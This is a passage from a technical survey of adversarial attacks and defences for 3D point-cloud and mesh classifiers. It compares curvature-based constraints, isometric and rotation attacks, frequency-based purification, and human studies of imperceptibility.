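CageAttack, the method of *Cage-Based Deformation*, deforms the space around an object instead of moving its points separately. It surrounds the cloud with a sphere made of triangles, the cage. It splits the fifth of the triangles that cover the most curved and densely sampled regions, and then spends 2,000 steps fitting the cage to the object while keeping its triangles smooth and similar in size. Each point is a weighted average of the cage's vertices $c_j$:

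$$p_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, c_j, \qquad \lambda_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \lambda_{ij} = 1 .$$

When the attacker moves each vertex $j$ by $\Delta c_j$, point $i$ moves by $\sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\Delta c_j$. If a point has weights 0.7 and 0.3 on two vertices and only the first vertex moves, by 0.1, the point moves by 0.07. Nearby points have similar weights, so they move similarly.

On PointNet, the attack withstood defences better than GeoA3 did. It succeeded on 67.6 per cent of shapes after outlier removal and 25.2 per cent after IF-Defense, compared with 48.0 and 13.7 per cent for GeoA3. Perturbations computed on PointNet also fooled DGCNN in 68.6 per cent of cases, but fooled the newer network PointMLP in 20.5 per cent.

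*Cage-Based Deformation* evaluates each attack at its highest success rate, using two curvature measures, a uniformity score, the distance between neighbours and the Laplacian loss from Mesh Attack. The results below show two of these measures for untargeted attacks on PointNet with ModelNet40. Lower values are better.

| Attack | Curvature (× 10⁻³) | Rank | Laplacian loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
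| CageAttack | 1.19 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| HiT-ADV | 1.28 | 2 | 3.475 | 7 |
| SI-Adv | 2.72 | 3 | 3.380 | 6 |
| kNN attack | 3.95 | 4 | 2.122 | 4 |
| GeoA3 | 4.37 | 5 | 0.961 | 3 |
| ε-ISO | 4.82 | 6 | 0.934 | 2 |
| 3D-Adv | 5.09 | 7 | 2.323 | 5 |
| Mesh Attack | 5.27 | 8 | 7.456 | 9 |
| IFGM (iterative gradient attack) | 7.23 | 9 | 5.304 | 8 |

CageAttack ranks first on both measures and the same two attacks rank last, but the order in between differs. HiT-ADV drops from second place to seventh, while ε-ISO, the isometry attack discussed below, rises from sixth to second. The rank correlation is 0.5, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Among the older attacks, HiT-ADV is therefore the least conspicuous by one measure and ε-ISO by the other.

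In a user study, ten people looked at the results of five attacks on 100 shapes and chose the most plausible result for each shape. They chose CageAttack 64.0 per cent of the time, HiT-ADV 20.7 per cent and ε-ISO 4.5 per cent. For these three attacks, the choices fit the curvature measure better than the Laplacian loss. But people chose Mani-ADV, which deforms the whole shape, 9.3 per cent of the time, about twice as often as ε-ISO. Its curvature value was 18.3, almost four times that of ε-ISO. The study had only ten participants and recorded only their first choices, so it gives at best weak support to the curvature measure.

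The low scores also depend on how carefully the attack builds its cage. When the cage was left as the initial sphere, without being subdivided or fitted to the object, the curvature measure rose from 1.19 to 7.80 and the Laplacian loss from 0.754 to 3.389. Both values are worse than those for 3D-Adv, which moves points individually. The uniformity score rose only from 0.287 to 0.296, so it would not have revealed the difference.

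### Topology changes with a curvature penalty

*Topo-ADV* penalises changes in curvature in an attack designed to change the shape's topology, meaning its connected pieces, loops and cavities. A finite set of points has none of these except separate pieces, so the attack uses persistent homology, a method for finding such structures at different scales. The method in effect grows a ball around every point. As the balls expand, they merge, form loops and enclose cavities, which later fill up. The method records the ball sizes at which each feature appears and disappears, and the difference between them is the feature's lifetime.

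The attack rewards changes in a summary of these lifetimes. For each kind of feature, it selects the 50 longest lifetimes and tries first to shorten them, then to lengthen them. It also penalises the mean squared change in a "scalar curvature proxy" calculated from each point's 16 nearest neighbours. The paper gives no formula for this proxy. The penalty compares each point with its own original position, not with the nearest clean point as in GeoA3.

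After every step, the attack removes the part of the displacement along the clean normal, which is the opposite of Wen and colleagues' normal projection. Points on a flat region therefore stay on the surface as they move, but points on a curved region leave it if they move far enough. With the limit of 0.55 per point, a point on a unit sphere could end up 0.14 above the surface.

*Topo-ADV* does not use GeoA3's curvature term to evaluate its results. It uses the difference in curvature standard deviation (CSD), which compares how widely curvature varies across the clean cloud and the altered one:

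$$\mathrm{CSD} = \lvert \mathrm{std}(P) - \mathrm{std}(P') \rvert .$$

If an attacker removed a bump from one side of a vase and added an identical bump to the other, this difference would be zero, but a point-by-point comparison would show both changes.

Even by this lenient measure, the attack didn't consistently keep the curvature change small. Among eleven attacks, its curvature change was the third lowest for PointNet on ModelNet40 (1.23), but the second highest for DGCNN on the same dataset (2.85) and the highest for DGCNN on ShapeNet Part (3.87). HiT-ADV had the lowest value in all four comparisons.

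The evidence that topology drives the attack is also weak. The attack fooled PointNet on 99.19 per cent of ModelNet40 shapes with only the misclassification loss, 99.09 per cent with the topological loss added, and 99.86 per cent with the complete method. The paper counts the topology as changed whenever the entropy of the lifetimes differs, which almost any movement of the points would achieve. The average entropy changed by −1.49 for cavities, but by at most 0.06 in either direction for connected pieces and loops. This shows that the pattern of cavities across scales changed, but the visible object may not have gained or lost a hole.

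CSD values also vary between papers. For GeoA3 on PointNet and ModelNet40, *Cage-Based Deformation* reports 0.439 and *Topo-ADV* reports 1.71, although both report the same success rate (100 per cent) and uniformity score (0.292). The attacks may have used different settings, or the two papers may estimate curvature differently. Until papers state their neighbourhood size and curvature formula, CSD values can be compared reliably only within one table.

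### A defence that expects high frequencies

*PWAVEP* describes a defence that tries to remove adversarial perturbations from a point cloud before the network classifies it. The method assumes that imperceptible perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies. To define frequency without a mesh, it links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and uses the Laplacian of this graph, whose eigenvectors $u_k$ are analogous to the vibration patterns on a surface.

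The argument for the assumption compares perturbations with the same total L2 norm. The Chamfer distance has an upper bound that depends only on this norm, whatever the frequency. The earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud into the other, has a different bound. For a perturbation Δ of one coordinate,

$$\mathrm{EMD} \le \frac{\sqrt{|E|}}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{k \ge 2} \frac{\hat\Delta_k^2}{\lambda_k}} ,$$

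where N is the number of points, |E| is the number of links in the graph, $\hat\Delta_k$ is the amount of pattern $u_k$ in the perturbation, and $\lambda_k$ is that pattern's eigenvalue. The bound therefore falls as the frequency rises. When neighbouring points move in opposite directions, much of the movement cancels out. When a whole region moves together, it doesn't.

An upper bound alone doesn't show that the distance itself falls, so *PWAVEP* also tests this. It divides the spectrum into ten bands and adds a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 to each band in turn. The Chamfer distance stayed almost constant, while the earth mover's distance fell clearly as the frequency rose. In the paper's example images, the low-frequency perturbation visibly bends the object and the high-frequency one looks like fine noise.

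Curvature distortion would rank these perturbations in the opposite order, because for the same displacement it rises with frequency. Part of the conflict may come from how people view the shapes, since jitter is more obvious on a rendered surface than in a cloud of dots. The size of the change also matters, because a norm of 2 spread over 1,024 points means a typical movement of about 0.06, which is large for a smooth bend. The test supports the assumption for attackers who minimise earth mover's distance, but it doesn't establish that people overlook high frequencies.

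The defence uses wavelets, patterns limited to one region and one range of frequencies, so it can filter one part of a cloud without blurring the rest. It gives each point a risk score that combines how strongly the network's loss responds to the fine wavelets there with how unusual the spacing around the point is. It deletes the 1 per cent of points with the highest scores. For the next 9 per cent, it sets the most influential fine wavelet coefficient to zero and rebuilds the cloud.

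The following table shows PointNet's accuracy on attacked shapes. The low-pass filter, a simpler defence from the same paper, removes all high frequencies.

| Attack | ModelNet40, no defence (%) | ModelNet40, low-pass filter (%) | ModelNet40, PWAVEP (%) | ShapeNet, low-pass filter (%) | ShapeNet, PWAVEP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 0.0 | 82.4 | 83.8 | 96.3 | 96.9 |
| GeoA3 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 90.3 |
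| GSDA | 0.0 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| SI-Adv | 0.0 | 68.4 | 75.5 | 94.1 | 94.4 |
| HiT-ADV | 5.3 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 59.9 | 79.7 |

Both defences recover most of the accuracy except against HiT-ADV, and PWAVEP lowers accuracy on unaltered shapes by only about one percentage point. On ShapeNet, accuracy after purification was lowest under HiT-ADV, out of five attacks, for all four networks tested. For PointNet, the low-pass filter did worse against HiT-ADV than ordinary outlier removal did (59.9 against 78.2 per cent). This would be expected if HiT-ADV, which moves neighbouring points together, puts more of its perturbation into low frequencies.

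Purification doesn't necessarily restore the original shape either. For SI-Adv attacks on DGCNN with ModelNet40, it reduced the average Chamfer distance from the clean cloud by only 6 per cent, from 0.00152 to 0.00143, yet accuracy rose from almost zero to 74.5 per cent. An attacker who knew of the filter could try to fool the network by perturbing only the low frequencies, as the 40-pattern mesh attacks do. A defence that preserves the broad shape would then have little to remove.

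## Isometry and Gaussian curvature as constraints

A low-frequency deformation can pass a frequency filter and still stretch an object out of proportion. An isometry constraint prevents stretching. The attacker may bend the surface but must preserve distances measured along it.

### What an isometry preserves

An isometry between two surfaces is a smooth one-to-one map that preserves the length of every curve. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania define it as a map that preserves the inner products of tangent vectors, which determine angles and areas as well as lengths. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube is only locally isometric to the flat sheet, because small pieces keep their distances but joining the edges creates a shorter route between points on either side of the seam. Rigid motions also preserve straight-line distances through space, but rolling does not.

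Gauss proved in 1827 that isometries preserve Gaussian curvature. One way to see why is to draw a small circle on the surface, with its radius ρ measured along the surface, and to measure its circumference L(ρ). The shortfall from the flat value of 2πρ gives the Gaussian curvature at the centre:

$$K = \lim_{\rho \to 0} \frac{3\,\big(2\pi\rho - L(\rho)\big)}{\pi \rho^3}.$$

On a sphere of radius 1, a circle with geodesic radius ρ = 0.1 has circumference L = 0.6273, compared with 0.6283 in the plane, and the formula gives the correct Gaussian curvature, K = 1.0. An isometry changes neither ρ nor L, so it can't change K. It can change mean curvature, as *Differential Geometry III, Term 2 (Section 10)* (Tumarkin, 2017) shows with the plane and the cylinder.

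On a mesh, the angles around a vertex v play the same role:

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A(v)},$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles of the triangles that meet at v, and A(v) is the area around it. The angles add up to 360 degrees on a flat patch, to 270 at the corner of a cube and to more than 360 at a saddle. Since the lengths of a triangle's edges determine its angles, a deformation that keeps every edge length also keeps K at every vertex.

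Gauss's theorem doesn't work in reverse. If someone stretches a flat rubber sheet to twice its length, K is zero before and after. An exercise in UC Irvine's *Math 162B* gives a curved example, which compares a funnel with a helicoid:

$$(u\cos v,\; u \sin v,\; \ln u) \quad\text{and}\quad (u\cos v,\; u \sin v,\; v).$$

Points with the same u and v on the funnel and the helicoid have the same Gaussian curvature, $-1/(1+u^2)^2$. But the path from u = 1 to u = 2 at constant v has length 1.22 on the funnel and 1 on the helicoid.

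### The ε-isometric attack and its theorem

Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, use Gaussian curvature to keep altered objects looking natural. Exact isometry would be too strict for many closed objects. A complete sphere, for instance, can't bend smoothly at all without stretching. Their attack, ε-ISO, therefore aims for a looser condition. A smooth, invertible map φ between two surfaces is ε-isometric if there is a constant n such that every local curve C satisfies

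$$(1 - n\varepsilon)\, s(C) < s(\varphi(C)) < (1 + n\varepsilon)\, s(C),$$

where s is length. If nε = 0.05, no such curve may become more than 5 per cent longer or shorter.

Under their theorem, two surfaces are ε-isometric if their Gaussian curvatures differ by less than ε at every pair of matching points. The rubber sheet is a counterexample if n has to be the same for every ε, because stretching it doubles lengths without changing its curvature. If n may depend on ε and on the surfaces, the theorem holds for closed surfaces but barely limits distortion, because any smooth, invertible map between closed surfaces stretches curves by a limited factor, and a large enough n covers it. With ε = 0.01, an n slightly above 100 allows lengths to double.

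The proof describes each point near v by its distance ρ from v along the surface and its direction θ. Lengths then follow from $ds^2 = d\rho^2 + G\,d\theta^2$, and the Gaussian curvature determines G. Miao and colleagues solve for G as if K were constant around v, and keep the first terms of a series that is accurate close to v:

$$G \approx \rho^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}K\rho^4 .$$

If the two curvatures differ by less than ε, the two values of G differ by less than $\varepsilon\rho^4/3$. This is a reasonable local approximation, but it compares points with the same ρ and θ on both surfaces, so it assumes that the map already preserves distances from v, which is much of what the theorem is supposed to prove. An attack matches points by vertex number, which doesn't guarantee that those distances are preserved. According to a problem sheet from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the funnel and helicoid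 are an exercise in do Carmo's differential geometry textbook. Miao and colleagues cite that textbook for their definitions.

### The loss that the attack minimises

Like Mesh Attack, ε-ISO moves the vertices of a mesh and samples points from the altered triangles. It minimises the classification loss for a chosen wrong label plus a multiple of

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n_v}\sum_{v} \big(K(v') - K(v)\big)^2 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{Lap}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{edge}} .$$

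Here $n_v$ is the number of vertices and v′ is the new position of v. The weights are 1.0 for the Gaussian term, 0.2 for a Laplace term and 0.8 for an edge-length term. Miao and colleagues added the last two terms to stop the surface from intersecting itself. The Laplace term resembles Mesh Attack's Laplacian loss. Because the Gaussian term is an average, even a very low value does not guarantee the pointwise bound that the theorem requires.

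On flat regions, the Gaussian term also penalizes spikes strongly but fine roughness very little. In the earlier example, raising a vertex by 0.01 changes the mean curvature there by 2 and the Gaussian curvature by about 4. Raising it by only 0.001 changes them by 0.2 and 0.04. This tenfold reduction in height shrinks the squared change in Gaussian curvature ten thousandfold, compared with a hundredfold for mean curvature.

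The following results are for targeted attacks on ModelNet40 with 250 optimisation steps and 1,024 sampled points. The last two columns are for PointNet, and the Gaussian distance is the average squared change in K.

| Attack | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) | Chamfer distance | Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN attack | 14.8 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 0.0034 | 0.0096 |
| GeoA3 | 19.7 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 0.0066 | 0.0037 |
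| Mesh Attack | 88.1 | 94.8 | 66.8 | 0.0054 | 0.0048 |
| ε-ISO | 98.5 | 99.6 | 84.2 | 0.0031 | 0.0004 |

Mesh Attack is the fairest comparison because the success rates in the upper two rows are the earlier ones, measured on reconstructed meshes. ε-ISO outperforms Mesh Attack on all three networks with a smaller Chamfer distance. Its low Gaussian distance is less informative, since only ε-ISO minimises that measure.

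Whether ε-ISO or Mesh Attack succeeds more often depends on the defence. On PointNet, when points were removed at random, ε-ISO succeeded in 79.9 per cent of cases and Mesh Attack in 87.4 per cent. Under IF-Defense, which rebuilds the surface, ε-ISO had the higher success rate, at 60.5 per cent compared with 49.1 per cent for Mesh Attack.

### The search for the worst transformation

A scanner may capture a printed object from an unexpected angle, so the altered shape has to fool the network after rotation and other transformations. The usual method, expectation over transformation (EOT), minimises the average loss over random transformations. An attack can have a low average loss and still fail at a few angles. Miao and colleagues instead use maxima over transformation (MaxOT), which searches for the transformations under which the attack does worst and adjusts the shape to work better under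 those.

An inner loop searches for transformations that produce a high loss. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a function and its own uncertainty from a few samples, to predict the loss for untried transformations. The search starts from the transformation with the largest expected improvement over the highest loss found so far, and follows the gradient to increase the loss further. The method then adds the new measurements to the model and starts again elsewhere. This produces a varied set of difficult transformations, which matters because the loss has many separate peaks.

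The table shows success rates under rotation.

| How the attack chooses transformations | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (EOT) | 76.2 | 74.3 | 65.7 |
| Worst case, from random starting points | 80.6 | 81.1 | 70.3 |
| Worst case, from predicted starting points (MaxOT) | 82.5 | 84.1 | 72.4 |

Most of the gain comes from training against the worst cases, and the statistical model adds two or three percentage points. Robustness to rotation increases distortion. On PointNet, both the Chamfer distance and the Gaussian distance are more than twice as large as for the basic attack.

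For the physical test, Miao and colleagues printed and scanned 100 objects, 50 made with MaxOT and their 50 counterparts made with EOT. They report success rates on PointNet of 80.12 per cent for MaxOT and 72.36 per cent for EOT. Fifty objects scanned and classified once each can only give even percentages, so these rates must be based on something else, perhaps several samples per scan. The difference is about four objects in 50 and could be due to chance.

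Miao and colleagues conclude that printing barely reduced MaxOT's success rate, which was 82.5 per cent in digital tests. That is correct if the 50 objects included digital failures as well as successes. If they picked only digital successes, printing and scanning undid about a fifth of the attacks, much as in the earlier tests with 15 objects. They also say that older attacks lose their effect because folds and self-intersections confuse the scanner, but their comparison of printed objects includes only the two versions of their own attack.

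### Tubes and ripples

Rolling a square sheet of area 1 into a tube gives it a radius of 0.16 and a mean curvature of 3.1 everywhere. The curvature distortion is therefore 3.1, about the same as for the smooth targeted attacks on FAUST, while the Gaussian term is zero. An isometry constraint is meant to allow this kind of bending, but as a result it does little to limit the overall shape.

Ripples are a more practical problem for an attack that is supposed to look natural. Suppose an attacker adds ten parallel ripples to the same flat sheet, each rising and falling by 0.005. The average displacement is only 0.003, and the curvature distortion is about 6, twice that of the tube. The Gaussian curvature is still zero because the surface stays straight along the ripples.

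A term based only on Gaussian curvature (K) would not penalise these ripples, or flutes cut along the length of a column. But on a ball of radius 1, small ripples change K by about twice as much as mean curvature (H), so the term does penalise them. This weakness matters most for flat panels and cylinders, which are common in the furniture and other man-made objects of ModelNet40.

The Laplace term discourages ripples because a vertex on a crest lies above the centre of its neighbours. Its strength depends on the mesh. For a mean curvature of 6, the vertex is offset by 0.0012 when edges are 0.02 long and by 0.0003 when they are 0.01 long. The effect of the edge-length term is harder to judge because Miao and colleagues give no formula for it. A penalty on length would miss ripples that draw the sheet inwards instead of stretching it. Miao and colleagues describe the term as a measure of smoothness,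 which fits the angle penalty that Mesh Attack uses under the same name. That penalty is 1 for a right-angled fold but only about 0.0009 for a 14-degree fold, so it would hardly affect gentle ripples.

Both terms also depend only on the altered mesh, so flattening the ripples of a real washboard would lower their values, and the Gaussian term would not penalize the change. The complete loss therefore increases the penalty for adding ripples to a smooth object but does not rule them out.

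Miao and colleagues' tests suggest that the extra terms do much of the visible smoothing. Even with the Gaussian term in place, objects became uneven in places when the Laplace term had a lower weight, and large areas cut through each other when the edge term did. Dropping either the Laplace or the edge term entirely raised the success rate on PointNet by less than one percentage point.

Miao and colleagues also replaced Gaussian with mean curvature in the loss, and report that the objects looked less smooth and natural. This counts against a penalty based on mean curvature, but the evidence is pictures without scores. They do not mention adjusting the penalty's weight, which matters because the two curvatures have different units. In the example of the raised vertex, the squared change in Gaussian curvature is four times the squared change in mean curvature at a height of 0.01, but only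 a twenty-fifth of it at 0.001. Part of the visual difference could therefore come from a penalty that was too weak or too strong. Miao and colleagues instead explain the result by their theorem, but the theorem can't support that explanation.

### Rotating an object to fool a classifier

Like curvature distortion, the Gaussian term is zero for an attack that only moves or rotates the object. *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies such attacks. It uses "isometry" for maps that preserve straight-line distances in space, which excludes rolling or rippling a surface. Centring removes shifts, so the remaining maps are rotations and reflections, represented by the matrices $A$ that satisfy $A^\top A = I$.

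Their black-box attack chooses three rotation angles, one for each axis. It divides the possible angles into 64 regions and keeps a running estimate of how often rotations from each region fool the network. For every attempt, it draws a plausible success rate for each region from these estimates, picks the region with the highest draw and tries random angles within it. This method, Thompson sampling, favours regions that have worked before but still explores the others. The estimates carry over from one object to the next.

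The networks had seen shapes rotated about the vertical axis during training, but not tilted ones. Success rates on ModelNet40 were as follows:

| Rotations tried per object | PointNet (%) | PointNet++ (%) | DGCNN (%) | RS-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 85.7 |
| 10 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 96.8 |

A single rotation is usually enough to fool the classifier, so searching for a good one adds little. Small rotations succeed much less often. With up to 100 attempts on PointNet, the success rate was 98.2 per cent when each angle could reach 22.5 degrees, 69.5 per cent at 11.25 degrees and 5.5 per cent at 2.8 degrees.

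Zhao and colleagues also developed a white-box attack that starts from the best rotation and then lets A depart from a true isometry. It keeps the departure small by penalising

$$\sigma(A^\top A - I) = \max_{x \neq 0} \left| \frac{\lVert Ax \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} - 1 \right| ,$$

the largest relative change in any squared length. This attack succeeded in 95.5 per cent of cases with starting rotations of at most 2.8 degrees, a range that Zhao and colleagues call imperceptible. But the average penalty was 0.287, which corresponds to stretching the object by 13 per cent in some direction or shrinking it by 16. The largest value, 2.6, means that at least one object became almost twice as long. Since rotation alone succeeded in only 5.5 per cent of cases, nearly all of the success at small angles comes from changing the object's proportions.

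These attacks seem to transfer well between networks, but random rotations fool them nearly as often. Shapes computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN in 80.6 per cent of cases, while a single random rotation of the object fooled it in 79.6 per cent.

### Drift in surface attacks

Mariani and colleagues added a penalty on the position of the mesh's centre to rule out misclassifications caused by the shape drifting, which they call "accidental". Their attack was prone to drift because moving the whole mesh adds nothing to its neighbour-distance penalty. The band limit doesn't prevent drift either, since the smoothest vibration pattern is constant and therefore shifts the whole mesh.

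Rotation about the centre changes neither the neighbour distances nor the centre, so the added penalty doesn't prevent it. Mariani and colleagues randomly rotated the shapes in their datasets, which should have made the classifiers less sensitive to orientation. They don't report how often their attacks succeed after the altered shape is rotated back into alignment with the original.

### Adversarial example or missing invariance

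A rotated object can fit the definition of an adversarial example, because the attacker turns it on purpose and the network misclassifies it while a person still recognises it. In Zhao and colleagues' example, tilting a traffic cone fools PointNet, and cones lying on their side are common on roads. Anyone who can place an object in front of a scanner can carry out this attack without a printer or any knowledge of gradients. A lack of tilted cones in the training data does not excuse the error, because any adversarial example reveals a change that the network should have ignored.

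However, the most effective rotations are large and easy to notice. Anyone can see that a chair is upside down, so a budget that gives this rotation a size of zero fails to measure the change. If four out of five random rotations fool a network, its accuracy on rotated objects is poor, and testing can show this without an attacker. Mariani and colleagues take this view when they remark that the rotation attack affects only systems that are not orientation-invariant.

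The remedies differ too. Centring each shape before classifying it is enough to handle shifts, but rotation is harder. When Zhao and colleagues randomly rotated every training shape, PointNet's mean accuracy fell to 69.5 per cent. When they rotated only 10 to 30 per cent of the shapes, accuracy stayed near 90 per cent, but the rotation attack still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Other options are to turn each object to a standard orientation first or to build the network from features that don't depend on orientation, though these can take more computing time, add complexity or reduce accuracy. Full rotation invariance isn't always desirable, because a fallen cone can mean something different from a standing one.

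Rotations belong in the threat model of a deployed system whenever the attacker controls an object's orientation. In a comparison of surface attacks, however, they are a source of error, because they can cause misclassification without changing anything a surface budget measures. Researchers could separate the effects of rotation and deformation by reporting accuracy on randomly rotated, unaltered shapes and by aligning each altered shape with its original before classifying it. If an attack still succeeds after alignment, its success is due to the deformation.

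## What counts as imperceptible, and what people notice

An upside-down chair looks clearly different from an upright one beside it, but everyone still calls it a chair. Whether such a change counts as imperceptible depends on what the viewer has to judge. Papers on 3D attacks use the word for three different standards, often without specifying which one.

### Three standards

The strictest standard for imperceptibility is that viewers can't tell the altered shape from the original when they see both together. The second is that the altered shape looks ordinary on its own. The third is that viewers still assign it to its original class, however odd it looks.

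| Change | Looks the same beside the original | Looks ordinary alone | Keeps its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| vertices move too little to see | yes | yes | yes |
| a person's arm hangs 5 cm further out | no | yes | yes |
| a bottle grows a long spike | no | no | yes |
| a person in a wide step closes their legs and stands | no | yes | no |

Mariani and colleagues require an altered shape to be "imperceptibly close" to the original, which suggests a side-by-side comparison, but they ask readers to judge their results in isolation. A small deformation may be noticeable next to a shape that the viewer knows to be the original. They argue that people will hardly recognise it as tampering if they see the altered shape alone, or see both shapes without knowing which is the original. They believe that viewers in practice typically have no known original for comparison.

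Requiring only that an altered shape look ordinary is reasonable for a body scanner at an entrance, which has no earlier scan of the visitor in the same pose for comparison. A factory that checks a delivered part usually has the design file to compare it with, so looking ordinary would give the attacker little protection.

Lou and colleagues also reject the side-by-side standard. They call it a misconception that an attack must preserve the original shape exactly, and they accept any change that leaves the shape reasonable. But displacement norms, Chamfer distance and curvature distortion all compare the altered shape with the original, so none directly measures whether a shape looks ordinary by itself. For example, a body made 3 centimetres taller is measurably different from the original but still looks ordinary.

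### When the pose classifier is right

Mariani and colleagues compare the network's prediction with the label of the original shape, so they count the attack as a success when the network labels a body in a wide step as standing. But the attack works partly by changing the pose. If it brings the legs close enough together, the body is standing and the new prediction is correct.

A rough calculation shows that the usual measures would allow this. If the feet are 60 centimetres apart and the legs swing together, each foot moves 30 centimetres and points along the leg move about 15 on average. The legs make up about 36 per cent of the body's surface, so the average displacement over the whole body is between 5 and 6 centimetres. That is less than in the targeted attacks on FAUST, which moved vertices by 0.062 on average, or about 8 centimetres on an adult. A leg that swings as a rigid piece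 adds little to the penalty on neighbour distances, and curvature distortion rises mainly around the hips.

The published examples suggest that the attack usually changes a body far too little to give it a new pose. In one figure, Mariani and colleagues take three bodies in different poses and attack each one twice, once for each of the other two poses. They say a human observer clearly sees three groups of shapes, one for each original pose, whereas the network groups the shapes by target label.

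Adversarial training also provides some indirect evidence that few of the altered bodies had really taken on the target pose. Retraining the network on altered bodies with their original labels made it more accurate on unaltered ones. If many of the poses had changed, those labels would have been wrong and would probably have lowered accuracy.

This would be easy to check directly. Viewers could look at the altered bodies one at a time and choose which of the ten poses each one shows. An attack would count as successful only if most viewers chose the original pose. They would also have to label unaltered bodies, in case some poses are already ambiguous. Attacks on classifiers of faces and animals need the same check, because a smooth change in proportions can make a face look like a different person's.

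### What researchers asked viewers

The largest studies with human viewers tested GeoA3 and MeshAdv. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) attacks ordinary image classifiers by changing a 3D object instead of its picture. The attack renders the mesh as an image, then moves the vertices using the classifier's gradient, which is passed back through the renderer. A penalty on differences in displacement between neighbouring vertices keeps the change smooth. When the attack altered only the shape, it produced the chosen wrong label in at least 98.6 per cent of cases for every target class.

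Both teams recruited viewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table also includes the smaller study of CageAttack described above.

| Attack | Viewers | What they saw | What they had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 128 people, 1,500 answers | pictures of an original point cloud and two altered ones | which altered cloud looks more like the original | 82.06% chose GeoA3 over 3D-Adv |
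| MeshAdv | 49 people, 3,820 answers | one rendered object for 2 seconds | whether it belongs to its true class or the attacker's target class | 99.29% chose the true class |
| CageAttack | 10 people, 100 shapes | the results of five attacks | which result is the most plausible | 64.0% chose CageAttack, 20.7% HiT-ADV |

In the GeoA3 study, viewers chose which of two altered clouds looked more like the original, and they had to pick one even if both were obviously damaged. The rival attack, 3D-Adv, is known for its outliers, and GeoA3 penalises two distances as well as curvature, so the preference for GeoA3 can't be credited to the curvature term. Wen and colleagues randomised the order of the two clouds and limited each person to 30 answers. But they allowed up to 50 people to judge the same altered cloud, so the 1,500 answers could come from as few as 30 pairs.

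A study could test whether people can see the change by showing them the original cloud twice and the altered cloud once, then asking which is the odd one out. Viewers who saw no difference would guess correctly a third of the time.

The MeshAdv study tests recognition. A participant choosing between, for example, "aeroplane" and "bicycle" could answer correctly even if the aeroplane had visible dents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the changes are negligible to human perception and don't affect recognition, but the study supports only the second claim. It does rule out the problem with poses, because it shows that the objects still belonged to their original classes.

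The reported numbers don't quite fit together. Xiao and colleagues say each participant could complete at most 50 trials, so 49 people could give no more than 2,450 answers. The attack can also change an object's colours as well as its shape, and the overall rate combines both kinds of change.

The CageAttack study comes closest to testing whether a shape looks ordinary, but it too only ranks the attacks. None of these studies measures how often people shown a single shape suspect it has been altered. Such a test would mix altered and unaltered shapes and count false alarms as well as correct suspicions. If viewers suspected 60 per cent of the altered shapes but also 55 per cent of the unaltered ones, the attack would be well hidden. The detector network in the SAGA experiments had a similar task, but its input was coordinates, so its near-chance accuracy doesn't show what people would see.

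### Dots and shaded surfaces

The GeoA3 participants saw point clouds drawn as dots, which can hide a change that a shaded surface reveals. For example, a ball with a surface area of 1 might be drawn 560 pixels wide, with vertices 0.013 apart. If an attacker raises one vertex by 0.001, its dot moves by at most one pixel. On a shaded mesh, the same change tilts the six triangles around the vertex by about 5 degrees. In the simple lighting model that Xiao and colleagues use, the brightness a triangle gets from a lamp depends on the cosine of the angle between the light and the triangle's normal. With the light at 45 degrees, a triangle that tilts directly towards it becomes about 8 per cent brighter, and one that tilts directly away becomes about 9 per cent darker. This creates a light-and-dark patch about 26 pixels wide.

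The brightness of a shaded surface depends on its slope. Halving a ripple's wavelength while keeping its height doubles its slopes but quadruples its curvature. So to the extent that people judge a shape by its shading, curvature distortion may overstate how noticeable very fine ripples are compared with broader ones.

Wen and colleagues explain why people are so sensitive to outliers in point clouds. Viewers infer shape from motion, texture, shading and outlines, but a plain cloud has no texture or shading. They cite experiments in which outlines contributed most to perceived shape and the other cues helped only slightly. A point that sticks out makes the outline spiky, whereas a small shift within the outline is hard to see. A study that shows people plain dots therefore mainly tests whether they notice outliers. Wen and colleagues also mention that gallery visitors preferred gently curved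 shapes to sharp ones, but this is evidence about taste, and people may well overlook shapes they would dislike.

*A Multiscale Metric for 3D Mesh Visual Quality Assessment* (Lavoué, 2011) cites experiments suggesting that the quality of 2D views may not predict how good people think the 3D model looks. Someone who can turn an object round may notice a dent that a single picture hides.

### Hiding changes in complicated regions

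HiT-ADV, the attack by Lou and colleagues, tries to put its changes where people are least likely to see them. It estimates curvature κ at each point with the formula from GeoA3. It then measures how much κ varies among the k nearest neighbours N(p) of a point p:

$$S_2(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \big(\kappa(q)-\mu\big)^2},$$

where μ is the average of κ over these neighbours. On an evenly sampled sphere κ is the same everywhere, so the score is zero. On crumpled cloth it is high. The attack adds this score to the saliency score of Zheng and colleagues, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1. It chooses points with a high total as centres of deformation. Each centre moves its surroundings, with an effect that fades along a bell curve. A further penalty favours narrow curves in complicated regions and wide ones in smooth regions.

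Lou and colleagues explain this with the intuition that people know some areas should be smooth but have no firm expectation of the exact shape of a complicated area. This is less convincing for simple edges. The edge of a table scores high because the curvature varies sharply from the top to the side, but people expect the edge to be straight, so a dent in it would be obvious.

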